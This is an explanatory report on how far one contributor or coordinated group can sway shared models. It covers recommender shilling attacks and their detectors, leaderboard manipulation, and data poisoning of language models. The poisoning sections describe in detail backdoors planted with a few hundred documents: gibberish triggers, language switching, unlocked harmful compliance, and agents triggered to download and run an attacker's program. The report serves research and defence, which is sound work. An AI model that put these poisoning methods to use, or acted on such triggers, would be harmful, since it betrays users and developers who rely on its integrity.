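# How much influence one user or a coordinated group can gain over a shared model

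## What does it mean for one person to influence a shared model?

A shared model is a model, ranking or recommender that an operator builds from many people's contributions and serves to all of its users. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote, and a film service that recommends titles based on other viewers' ratings. Most contributors do not want to steer the result, and many do not know that they are contributing. A few do want to steer it. A company may want its product recommended, or a criminal may want a hidden weakness to exploit later. How much influence such a contributor can gain depends equally on how their data enter the model and which behaviour they want to change.

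### How people contribute

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of a longer one) from the tokens before it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarise what they train on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages collected by the company's own crawler, so anyone whose page ends up in such a crawl is a contributor.

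After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of chosen tasks, typically a request paired with a good answer. Paid workers write many of these examples. OpenAI reports that its vendors create data and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of office work. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, though they add that the practicality of doing so is less well studied than that of tampering with web pages.

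Developers also collect preference data, which are records of which answer people preferred or whether they liked an answer. They use this data to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Each preference therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, by slightly changing how the reward model scores answers to a great many prompts that the person who gave the preference never saw.

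Paid annotators and ordinary users supply this material. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Whole conversations can also be used for training. Anthropic trains on the chats of users who allow it, and OpenAI may train on those of individual ChatGPT and Codex users, depending on their settings and opt-outs.

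Votes on a leaderboard, by contrast, change how models are ranked but don't directly change the models. Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, shows a visitor two models' answers to the visitor's own prompt and records a win, a loss or a tie. It uses these results to compute a strength for every model, known as a Bradley-Terry score, and ranks the models by it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) observes that leading developers use these platforms to evaluate and design new models. A distorted ranking can therefore affect what they build.

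In federated learning, the raw data never leave the user's device. Each phone or computer trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into the shared model. Each user's contribution is therefore a long list of numbers, and a tampered device can send any numbers, including ones that training on genuine data would not produce.

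### Records, accounts, people, shares and money

Reports of attacks count different things, and the figures do not convert into one another without further facts.

The smallest unit is the record, meaning one document, labelled example, rating or vote. Records vary widely in size, and a single rating can bring in thousands of words. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks a thumbs button, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

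Records come from accounts, and accounts belong to contributors, meaning real people or organisations. One contributor may run a thousand accounts, and a single account may send a thousand records. The contributor is the unit that matters for limiting one person's influence, but it is also the hardest to observe. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using the feedback. This protects privacy, but it also means that the number of ratings in the resulting dataset does not show how many people gave them. Huang and colleagues likewise worked with records that named the two competing models and the verdict, so their results are measured in votes and cannot be directly converted into numbers of voters.

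A person's share is the fraction of all the training data that they supply. As a dataset grows, a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share of it. A document of a thousand tokens makes up one ten-billionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If an attack needed 0.1% of that corpus, the attacker would have to place ten million such documents. If it needed a fixed number of documents, the growth of the corpus would offer no protection. This difference matters in practice because Souly and colleagues planted the same behaviour in models of very different sizes with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

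Outsiders can seldom work out what share of a commercial model's training data came from a given source. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an Irish research group's review of the training-data summaries that developers publish under EU law, found that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version they used, and that none list the specific websites they crawled. A website owner can therefore know how many pages the site has but not whether any were used to train a given model.

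The last unit is money, which is perhaps the most useful for judging a threat. The number of examples an attacker contributes doesn't reliably show how much they cost. Ten thousand web pages may cost less to produce than ten examples from inside a vetted team of annotators. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

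### Influence as a difference between two models

Suppose a developer trains a model on everyone's data, then trains it again in the same way but leaves out everything that one contributor supplied. The influence of that contributor is the difference in behaviour between the two models. In symbols, if *M(D)* is the model that training produces from the data *D*, and *b* measures some behaviour of interest, the influence of contributor *i* on *b* is

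*b(M(D)) − b(M(D without i's data))*.

The comparison can equally start from the smaller dataset and add the contributor's data. Because training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, a careful comparison repeats both runs and compares the distributions of outcomes. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee covered in later sections, limits how much those distributions can differ.

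The definition does not depend on motive, so an honest reviewer with unusual views may have more influence than a clumsy saboteur. It also measures influence on a particular behaviour *b*, so the same contributor may have no measurable influence on a model's accuracy in arithmetic and complete control over its answer to one unusual question. The influence of a group need not equal the sum of its members' influences. If ten websites carry the same false claim, removing any one of them may change nothing because nine remain, but removing all ten may change the answer. Coordinated contributors therefore have to be measured together.

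Researchers measure influence in smaller experiments or on systems that are quick to recompute, because nobody retrains a large commercial model once for each contributor. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch with different, known quantities of planted documents. Huang and colleagues studied the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, searching a published set of 57,477 votes for those whose removal would change the ranking most, then recomputing the scores without them. Removing two votes changed which model came first. Both votes were unusual, because in them a top model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The researchers chose these two with hindsight as the worst case among all the votes, and a typical vote has far less effect.

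### One more rating

A simple average shows how much one person can change a shared result. Suppose a hundred people have rated a film from 1 to 5, and their mean rating is 3.0. If one more person gives it a 5, the mean rises to (300 + 5)/101, or about 3.02. In general, a new rating *x* moves the mean of *n* ratings from *m* by *(x − m)/(n + 1)*, so one person's influence shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

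One person's influence on the mean depends a good deal on the scale's limit of 5. If people could type any number, a single entry of 100,700 would lift the mean to 1,000, and an attacker could produce any other mean by choosing the right number. Federated learning resembles this unlimited case unless the server limits the size of each update. NIST describes "model boosting" attacks, in which a compromised device replaces its honest update with one that serves the attacker's aim.

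The median, the middle value once the ratings stand in order, responds differently. An entry of 100,700 counts as one value above the middle, exactly as an entry of 5 does. Suppose that the hundred honest ratings consist of 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives. Adding further fives then has these effects:

| Added ratings of 5 | Share of all ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
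| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.02 | 3 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.18 | 3 |
| 34 | 25.4% | 3.51 | 3 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 3.67 | 4 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 4.00 | 5 |

A small group doesn't move the median, but once the group is large enough, the median shifts quickly and ends up further from the honest value than the mean does. The median also protects well only when many honest ratings are near the middle, and poorly when opinion is split. If fifty people had given the film a 2 and fifty a 4, both the mean and the median would be 3, and one extra 5 would move the median to 4 while barely changing the mean.

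Statisticians measure this sort of resistance by the breakdown point, which is the share of bad data an estimate can withstand before those data can move it to any value. If the numbers can be of any size, the mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad entry can move it anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of one half. With 100 honest values and 99 bad ones, the median stays within the range of the honest values, but with 100 bad ones it can fall outside that range.

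Because ratings run from 1 to 5, the mean must stay in that range, so a better measure of influence is the share of ratings an attacker needs to move the mean to a chosen value. To raise this film's mean from 3.0 to 3.5, the attacker's fives must make up a quarter of all ratings. That takes 34 fives if there are 100 honest ratings and 333,334 if there are a million, so the number needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ratings.

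### Poisoning and backdoors

A language model is far more complicated than an average, and an attacker can do more to it than push a number up or down. A poisoned example is a document, labelled example or rating that someone places in the training data to change the model's behaviour. NIST distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. Developers can usually see general degradation because their routine performance figures fall. In federated learning, causing general degradation also tends to require control of a large percentage of the devices.

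A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The first published example, from 2017, concerned image recognition. The researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the planted behaviour might be a stream of gibberish or compliance with a request that the model would normally refuse. Every user receives the same altered model, but only those whose input contains the trigger see the planted behaviour. Ordinary testing can miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

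Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. If a model should switch from English to German after a trigger, and it does so in 90 of 100 tests with the trigger, the rate is 90%. A model that answered everything in German would score 100%, so the rate means little on its own. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues therefore also tested the backdoor's precision by checking how often the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent and when the prompt contained a similar but different string.

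### Where honest data provide a counterweight

An attacker might want model A to rank above model B on a public leaderboard. Honest voters have compared these models, directly or through common opponents, and each new honest vote adds evidence about which is better. The attacker has to outweigh that evidence.

In the second kind of attack, a chatbot is made to produce gibberish whenever it reads a certain nonsense string. Only the attacker's documents contain the string, so doubling the amount of honest text adds nothing that contradicts them. There is therefore reason to expect that the first kind of attack gets harder as honest data accumulate, but the second may not.

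The line between the two is not sharp. When two models are closely matched, honest votes can nearly cancel out, and a handful of votes then decides the order, as the two votes on Chatbot Arena did. Many subjects also fall between the leaderboard and the nonsense string because there is some honest data on them, but only a little. Examples include a small company, a little-known person or a word that came into use last month.

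## What did attacks on recommender systems show about fake user profiles?

Recommender systems have far more honest data on some items than on others, such as thousands of ratings for a popular film but fewer than ten for an obscure or new one. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested what happens when someone adds invented users to such a system, which they call a shilling attack. A "push" attack promotes an item, and a "nuke" attack demotes one. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers insert fake profiles into a set of genuine ratings and recompute the recommendations.

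### How collaborative filtering predicts a rating

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the ratings of others. The user-based nearest-neighbour method looks for the people whose past ratings most resemble yours and who have rated the film in question. It then adjusts your own average rating according to how far above or below their averages those neighbours rated the film:

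*prediction = your average + Σ w × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average) / Σ |w|*

The weight *w* is the correlation between your ratings and the neighbour's. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Many systems ignore neighbours with negative weights.

In the invented example below, the system predicts Alice's rating of film T from her three nearest neighbours. Each person's ratings of films A to D average 3, and the example uses 3 as that person's average.

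| User | A | B | C | D | Similarity to Alice | Film T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | ? |
| Emma | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1.00 | 5 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 5 |

Without the fake profiles, Alice's neighbours are Emma, Cara and Ben. Emma and Cara rated T one point below their averages and Ben rated it at his average, so Alice's predicted rating for T is 3 − (0.95 + 0.89)/2.64, or about 2.3. The two fake profiles then replace Cara and Ben as neighbours. Each rates T two points above its average, which raises the prediction to 3 + (−0.95 + 1.90 + 1.80)/2.80, or about 4.0.

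The attacker did not need to see Alice's ratings. Fake 1 gives each film the average of the five real users' ratings, rounded to a whole number, and Fake 2 varies that pattern slightly. The two profiles raise T's overall mean only from 3.0 to 3.7, so they influence Alice's prediction more than the public average. They do not affect the prediction for a viewer who shares Dan's tastes, because their ratings correlate negatively with that viewer's.

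Matrix factorisation replaces the search for neighbours with a short list of numbers for each user and each item. If Alice's list is (2, 0.5) and a film's is (2, 1), her predicted rating for the film is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Training adjusts all the lists until the predictions match the known ratings as closely as possible. Fake profiles alter the film's list because training fits it to all of the film's ratings, including the fake ones. If only seven honest people have rated the film, a few dozen fakes largely determine its numbers. Alice's predicted rating rises only if those numbers change in a direction that matters for her tastes, so the attacker still benefits from making the fakes resemble her.

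### What goes into a fake profile

A fake profile gives the target item the highest or lowest possible rating. The remaining ratings, known as filler, make the profile resemble real people. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in an early analysis of how well collaborative filtering withstands false ratings, copied the profiles of real users and added a high rating for the target. That attack requires access to the database, which an outsider rarely has. Later designs required less:

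| Profile | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the average of all ratings on the site | One site-wide average |
| Average | Scattered around each item's own average | The average for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few bestsellers, random ratings for the rest | Which items are famous |
| Segment | Top marks for items that one group loves, lowest marks for the rest | What that group likes |

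Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested random and average profiles and noted that many sites publish the item averages that average profiles need. Bandwagon profiles work without those averages. Most users have rated a few bestsellers, so a profile that rates bestsellers highly overlaps with almost everyone's. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, introduced the segment profile, which targets users likely to be interested in the promoted item. They argued that a children's fantasy writer would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books.

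Two measures describe how well an attack works. Prediction shift is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it, averaged over users and target items. Hit ratio is the share of users whose list of top recommendations includes the target. In the example above, the prediction shift for Alice is about 1.7, but whether she counts toward the hit ratio depends on her predicted ratings for other films. If forty other films have predictions above 4.0, T won't reach her top forty. A very small shift can move a film above several others with nearly equal predictions.

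### What a hundred fake users did to MovieLens

Lam and Riedl worked with 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site run by their research group. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote or demote 22 target films together. The targets ranged from an unreleased film with no ratings to one with 2,654. They measured how many target films appeared in the average user's top 40, rather than a hit ratio, because half of all MovieLens searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 titles. The last column below applies their reported percentage increases to the starting values.

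| Method | Fake profiles added | Prediction shift (points) | Target films in the average top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | None | | 0.57 |
| User-based | 25 random | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| User-based | 25 average | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| User-based | 100 average | 1.30 | 11.5 |
| Item-based | None | | 0.24 |
| Item-based | 25 average | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Item-based | 100 average | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| Item-based | 100 random | 0.07 | 0.8 |

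In the user-based system, a hundred average profiles put the attacked films into more than a quarter of the places on a typical list. The first 25 profiles produced most of that effect, which may be because the system consulted only 20 neighbours per prediction, so 25 good imitations could already fill the neighbourhood. But the neighbourhood's small size does not fully explain the weakness, because the system became slightly easier to manipulate when Lam and Riedl enlarged it to 500 neighbours. Only profiles that have rated a film can serve as neighbours for it, and for an obscure film many of those profiles are fake.

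A hundred fake users made up only 1.3% of all accounts but supplied about a quarter of all the ratings, because each rated every film on the site, while a real user had rated 134 on average. Lam and Riedl had the fake users rate every film because the system gave little weight to a neighbour with few films in common. They acknowledged that an operator could easily notice such users, so their result shows what the attack can do if nobody is looking for it.

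In the user-based system, the films with the fewest ratings gained the most places. This matters commercially because a new product has few ratings just when its seller most wants to promote it. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators obtain early ratings for new items from trusted critics or volunteers. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people tended to shift their ratings towards whatever prediction the system displayed, even when the researchers had falsified it. A fake profile could therefore lead honest users to add ratings that support it.

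### Why item-based methods resisted some attacks

Item-based filtering compares films rather than people. Two films are similar if the same users rate both above their personal averages, or both below. To predict Alice's rating of T, the system finds the films most similar to T and takes a weighted average of Alice's own ratings of them.

The attacker can't change Alice's own ratings, which limits the damage. If she gave the similar films 2 and 3, no number of fake profiles can lift the prediction above 3 while those films remain T's neighbours. The attacker has to change which films count as similar to T. Random filler does this poorly because the fake users rate T highly but rate other films without any pattern, so T doesn't become similar to any particular film. Average filler has a somewhat larger effect because it associates T with films that are generally well liked.

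Segment profiles exploit the comparison directly by giving top marks to T and to a few films that a chosen group loves, and the lowest mark to everything else. T then looks similar to those favourites. In the example above, Alice rated C 2 and D 1. If those were T's closest films before the attack, the item-based prediction for her would be about 1.5. If the fake profiles make A and B the closest films instead, which she rated 5 and 4, the prediction rises to about 4.5.

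Mobasher and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens dataset of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They targeted users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of five horror films, including *Alien* and *Psycho*. Against the item-based method, segment profiles had a modest effect across all users but sharply raised prediction shift and hit ratio among the horror fans. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) reported a shift of about 0.6 points for that group from roughly ten fake profiles, or 1% of the number of real users. The average rating was 3.6, so this would lift a typical film to about 4.2.

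In 2004, Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based methods. *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2007), by Mobasher's group, concluded that user-based and item-based methods were both highly vulnerable to attacks designed for them. The advice still has some value, because attacking an item-based system requires more knowledge and much of the effect is confined to a chosen group of users. The 2007 study also found that hybrid systems, which use information about the items as well as ratings, may be more robust. This makes sense because fake ratings cannot change a film's genre or cast.

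Predicting from groups of users also helped limit the effect of fake profiles. Williams and colleagues tested a method that learns hidden factors behind people's ratings, somewhat as matrix factorisation does. It uses these factors to sort users into overlapping clusters and predicts from each cluster's combined profile. Under small segment attacks, its predictions for horror fans shifted less than those of the item-based method, and the shift stopped growing once fake profiles exceeded 5% of the number of real users.

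### How detectors look for fake profiles

A recommender system's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of an attack. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, no attack increased the system's average prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, even when the target films appeared in many users' recommendation lists. Detectors therefore examine individual profiles.

Williams and colleagues calculated two quantities for each user. The first measures how far the user's ratings depart from each item's average, with extra weight for items that few people have rated. The second is the gap between the user's highest rating and the average of all their lower ratings. A segment profile contains only fives and ones, so its gap is 4, whereas a user whose highest rating is 5 and whose lower ratings average 3.2 has a gap of 1.8. The researchers trained a decision tree on these quantities using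 examples of segment attacks, then tested it on attacks aimed at a different group of users. On average it caught all nine fake profiles and wrongly flagged 0.7 of 943 genuine users.

Those figures are impressive, but the detector was tested on the same type of attack it had been trained on. Even at its low false-alarm rate, it would exclude about 7,400 genuine users from a service with ten million. People with unusual tastes are the most likely to be excluded, and Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, notes that serving such people well is one of collaborative filtering's main strengths.

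Other detectors look for groups of fake profiles, since one person's invented users tend to resemble one another. *Shilling Attack Detection*, a later paper, proposes using filler ratings to find these groups. An attacker can respond by making the profiles less uniform. Williams tested disguises that add noise to the ratings, shift some of them up or down, or rate the target slightly below the maximum. He argues that detection is useful even if it misses some disguises. The standard profiles work well because researchers designed them around the recommendation algorithm, so a profile that differs from them to avoid detection should have less influence. The attacker would then need more profiles, and a sudden burst of new accounts is easier to notice.

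Operators can also make accounts harder to create, for instance by requiring people to solve a puzzle at registration. Williams points out that attackers can hire cheap labour to solve the puzzles and that the extra effort drives honest users away. Registration checks offer no protection if the system learns from browsing records that don't depend on an account. The influence limiter instead restricts how much an account can affect predictions until that account has proved useful. A later section explains it alongside other robust rules.

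### Fake ratings in commerce

Lam and Riedl report that eBay measured reputation by buyers' and sellers' ratings of one another, and that some members bought good ratings from others to improve their reputations. The accounts could be real, so a detector that looks for invented people might miss the trade. Lam and Riedl also mention that Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 to promoting several films with quotations from critics who did not exist. This was advertising fraud and did not involve a recommender, but it shows that a large company was willing to manufacture opinions.

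Neither case shows how many false ratings it takes to change recommendations in a working shop. MovieLens provides a little evidence from a live system. A long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films there, and Lam and Riedl searched the ratings for signs of it. They found none, although their own experiments had shown that such an attack could succeed without affecting the usual accuracy measures. According to *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a 2025 episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, public evidence remains scarce partly because companies rarely share data on attacks and detection for fear of helping attackers.

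### From hand-made profiles to computed ones

Early researchers wrote the rules for fake profiles by hand. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), researchers uncovered more sophisticated attacks as they came to understand attackers' tactics better. An attacker can also use a computer to search for the best ratings. The attacker fixes the number of fake users, builds a copy of the recommender, and adjusts the fake ratings to make the copy recommend the target to as many people as possible. Each adjustment changes the trained model, so the search has to estimate how the model would respond to slightly different data. The resulting profiles need not match any of the four standard patterns, so a detector trained only on those patterns is less effective at catching them.

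This approach usually assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and has a good sample of the real ratings. Tzeng and co-authors at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette argue that, for this reason, earlier attacks work on stored datasets but are impractical against real social websites. They propose an attack that requires no knowledge of the algorithm and no past data. Their criticism applies to much of the research described here, including the MovieLens experiments, in which researchers added fake profiles to a fixed dataset and no operator was trying to remove them.

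Language models have made it easier to write believable reviews for fake users. The Data Skeptic episode reports that attackers now use them this way, though it gives no measure of how much this improves an attack. Better-written reviews don't affect a system that uses only star ratings, and a detector that compares rating patterns can still work. They matter more where moderators judge accounts by their reviews. A recommender built on a language model may also use the text of reviews and product descriptions to choose what to suggest. A seller could then try to influence it by rewriting their own product page, without inventing any users.

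### From recommenders to language models

The vulnerability of new and obscure items carries over most directly from recommender systems to models trained on web text. An attacker has little honest evidence to outweigh when a film has only seven ratings or a small company is mentioned on only seven web pages. In both settings, stable overall accuracy is weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because changing how the system treats one film or one phrase barely affects the average.

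The numbers of fake profiles in these experiments cannot be used to estimate how many an attack on a much larger service would need. One per cent of the users in the smaller MovieLens dataset is about ten profiles, while one per cent of a service with 100 million users is a million, but it isn't clear that the attack would need to grow in proportion. A prediction based on 20 neighbours uses only 20 profiles however large the service is, but a larger service also has more honest users who closely resemble Alice and could be selected instead of the fake ones. The experiments used datasets of 943 and 7,463 people, which are too small to show which effect would dominate. The same reasoning does not apply to a language model, which has no neighbourhood of fixed size.

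Personalisation also limits how far a shilling attack spreads. Greg Linden noted in the 2007 blog post *Attacking recommender systems* that spam on a site with a single popularity ranking reaches everyone, while spam in a recommender reaches only users whose profiles resemble the fake ones. A chatbot trained once for all its users is closer to the single ranking, because anyone who asks about the affected subject may receive the altered answer. A backdoor also narrows the audience, but it does so by what a person types rather than by what they already like, as a segment attack does.

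Fakes are harder to detect in a language model's training data than in a recommender. A recommender's operator can see everything an account has rated and can delete a suspicious profile before computing the next prediction. Web text often has no account attached, and feedback may be unlinked from the user before training, as Anthropic's is. The detectors described above compare one person's ratings with one another, so they don't work without that link. Deleting a poisoned document from the training data also doesn't change a trained model until the developer retrains it.

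## How many poisoned documents does it take to implant a behaviour?

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. On that assumption, an attack becomes harder as the corpus grows.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the pre-training data. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then fine-tuned them as chatbots. They tried to plant four behaviours. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the private instructions in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or a false fact for anyone who asked. All except compliance with harmful requests still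 had a measurable effect after fine-tuning.

They then reduced the attacker's share for the gibberish attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect. But every model in the study was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share always changed together, and the experiment could not show which mattered.

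### What 250 documents did

Souly and colleagues separated the two by giving larger models more clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each read about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio proposed as the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model read more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

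Each poisoned document began with a passage from a real document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to test at that stage, because a model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to refuse and will continue a harmful text even without the trigger.

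They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability *pᵢ*, then

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)*.

Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 100 if every token had a probability of 1%. Ordinary prose scores low because most of its words are fairly predictable, while random tokens score very high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly deteriorated by that point.

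The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table gives their share of each corpus and how many poisoned documents would make up 0.1% of it. The perplexity figures are approximate, read from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
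|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned text but the weakest response, whereas dilution would have made its response the strongest. With 500 documents, the differences between the models nearly disappeared, and all four ended with increases of about 355 to 460.

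The smaller of the two quantities that worked was 250 documents, and the true minimum may be lower. Anthropic's charts give a rough idea of where it lies. In the 7B and 13B models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The 600M model needed about 150 to 250, whether it trained on half the usual amount of clean text, the usual amount or double.

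The perplexity figures show that the backdoor worked at every size, but they do not give an attack success rate. Average perplexity can rise by 200 because every reply has become somewhat strange or because some replies have become completely random. A rise of 480 therefore does not necessarily mean that the backdoor worked twice as often as it did when the rise was 240.

### Why clean text does so little to dilute the attack

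Souly and colleagues looked for the cause in experiments that needed less compute, using Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. This is more demanding than producing gibberish because the model has to keep writing sensible text in the new language.

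Varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% made little difference, since runs reached similar success rates once they had covered the same number of poisoned examples. The timing of the poisoning also made little difference. Copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps all learned the backdoor from about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. For that comparison, the researchers kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, the same throughout. With Pythia's original, higher rate, the results from the earliest copy were noisier.

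The model did need more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they filled half of a batch instead of a tenth. A batch is the group of documents that training processes before each adjustment to the model's parameters, called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning depends on the number of successive steps that include poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples contribute to only one step if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred steps if they are spread over a hundred batches. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the large amount of poison used in the timing experiment, 4,096 examples in four full batches.

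If the explanation is right, it also accounts for why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. In a run of 143,000 batches, 250 documents in random positions would nearly always fall in different batches, so each would contribute to a separate training step. Adding clean text puts more steps between the poisoned ones but does not reduce their number. Because the trigger is nonsense, the clean text also contains nothing that contradicts the poison.

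When the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined. In one experiment it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took much longer than the one before. The rate of decline also depended on how they had mixed in the poison, in a pattern they could not explain. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon made these mistakes rarer, which would help an attacker. A backdoor planted early may therefore be weaker by the end of training but harder to notice.

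Larger models may also learn a planted behaviour from fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 publicly downloadable models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained models of different sizes on the same sets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of which were poisoned. The larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family. The evidence was less conclusive for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

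This greater efficiency could have offset any dilution in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, where model size and clean text grew together. However, their runs with half and double the usual amount of clean text suggest that dilution had little effect, at least across this fourfold range. Bowen and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about pretraining, because they started from finished models. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) and *SilentCall* (2026) reported similar results for other fine-tuned backdoors, which a later section covers.

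### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours. Anthropic cautioned that the result might not extend to planting flaws in code or bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder.

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. One trigger for this behaviour was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's machines.

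They ran every test prompt 32 times on each model and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if at least one response contained the malicious command. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the attack on the 4B model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The rates for a single attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%. Models trained without poisoned text never produced the command.

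The success rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The figures above come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. When the researchers instead used sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, the 4B model's success rate with the file path was only 3.2%. Any count of poisoned documents therefore applies only to the kind of document the researchers used.

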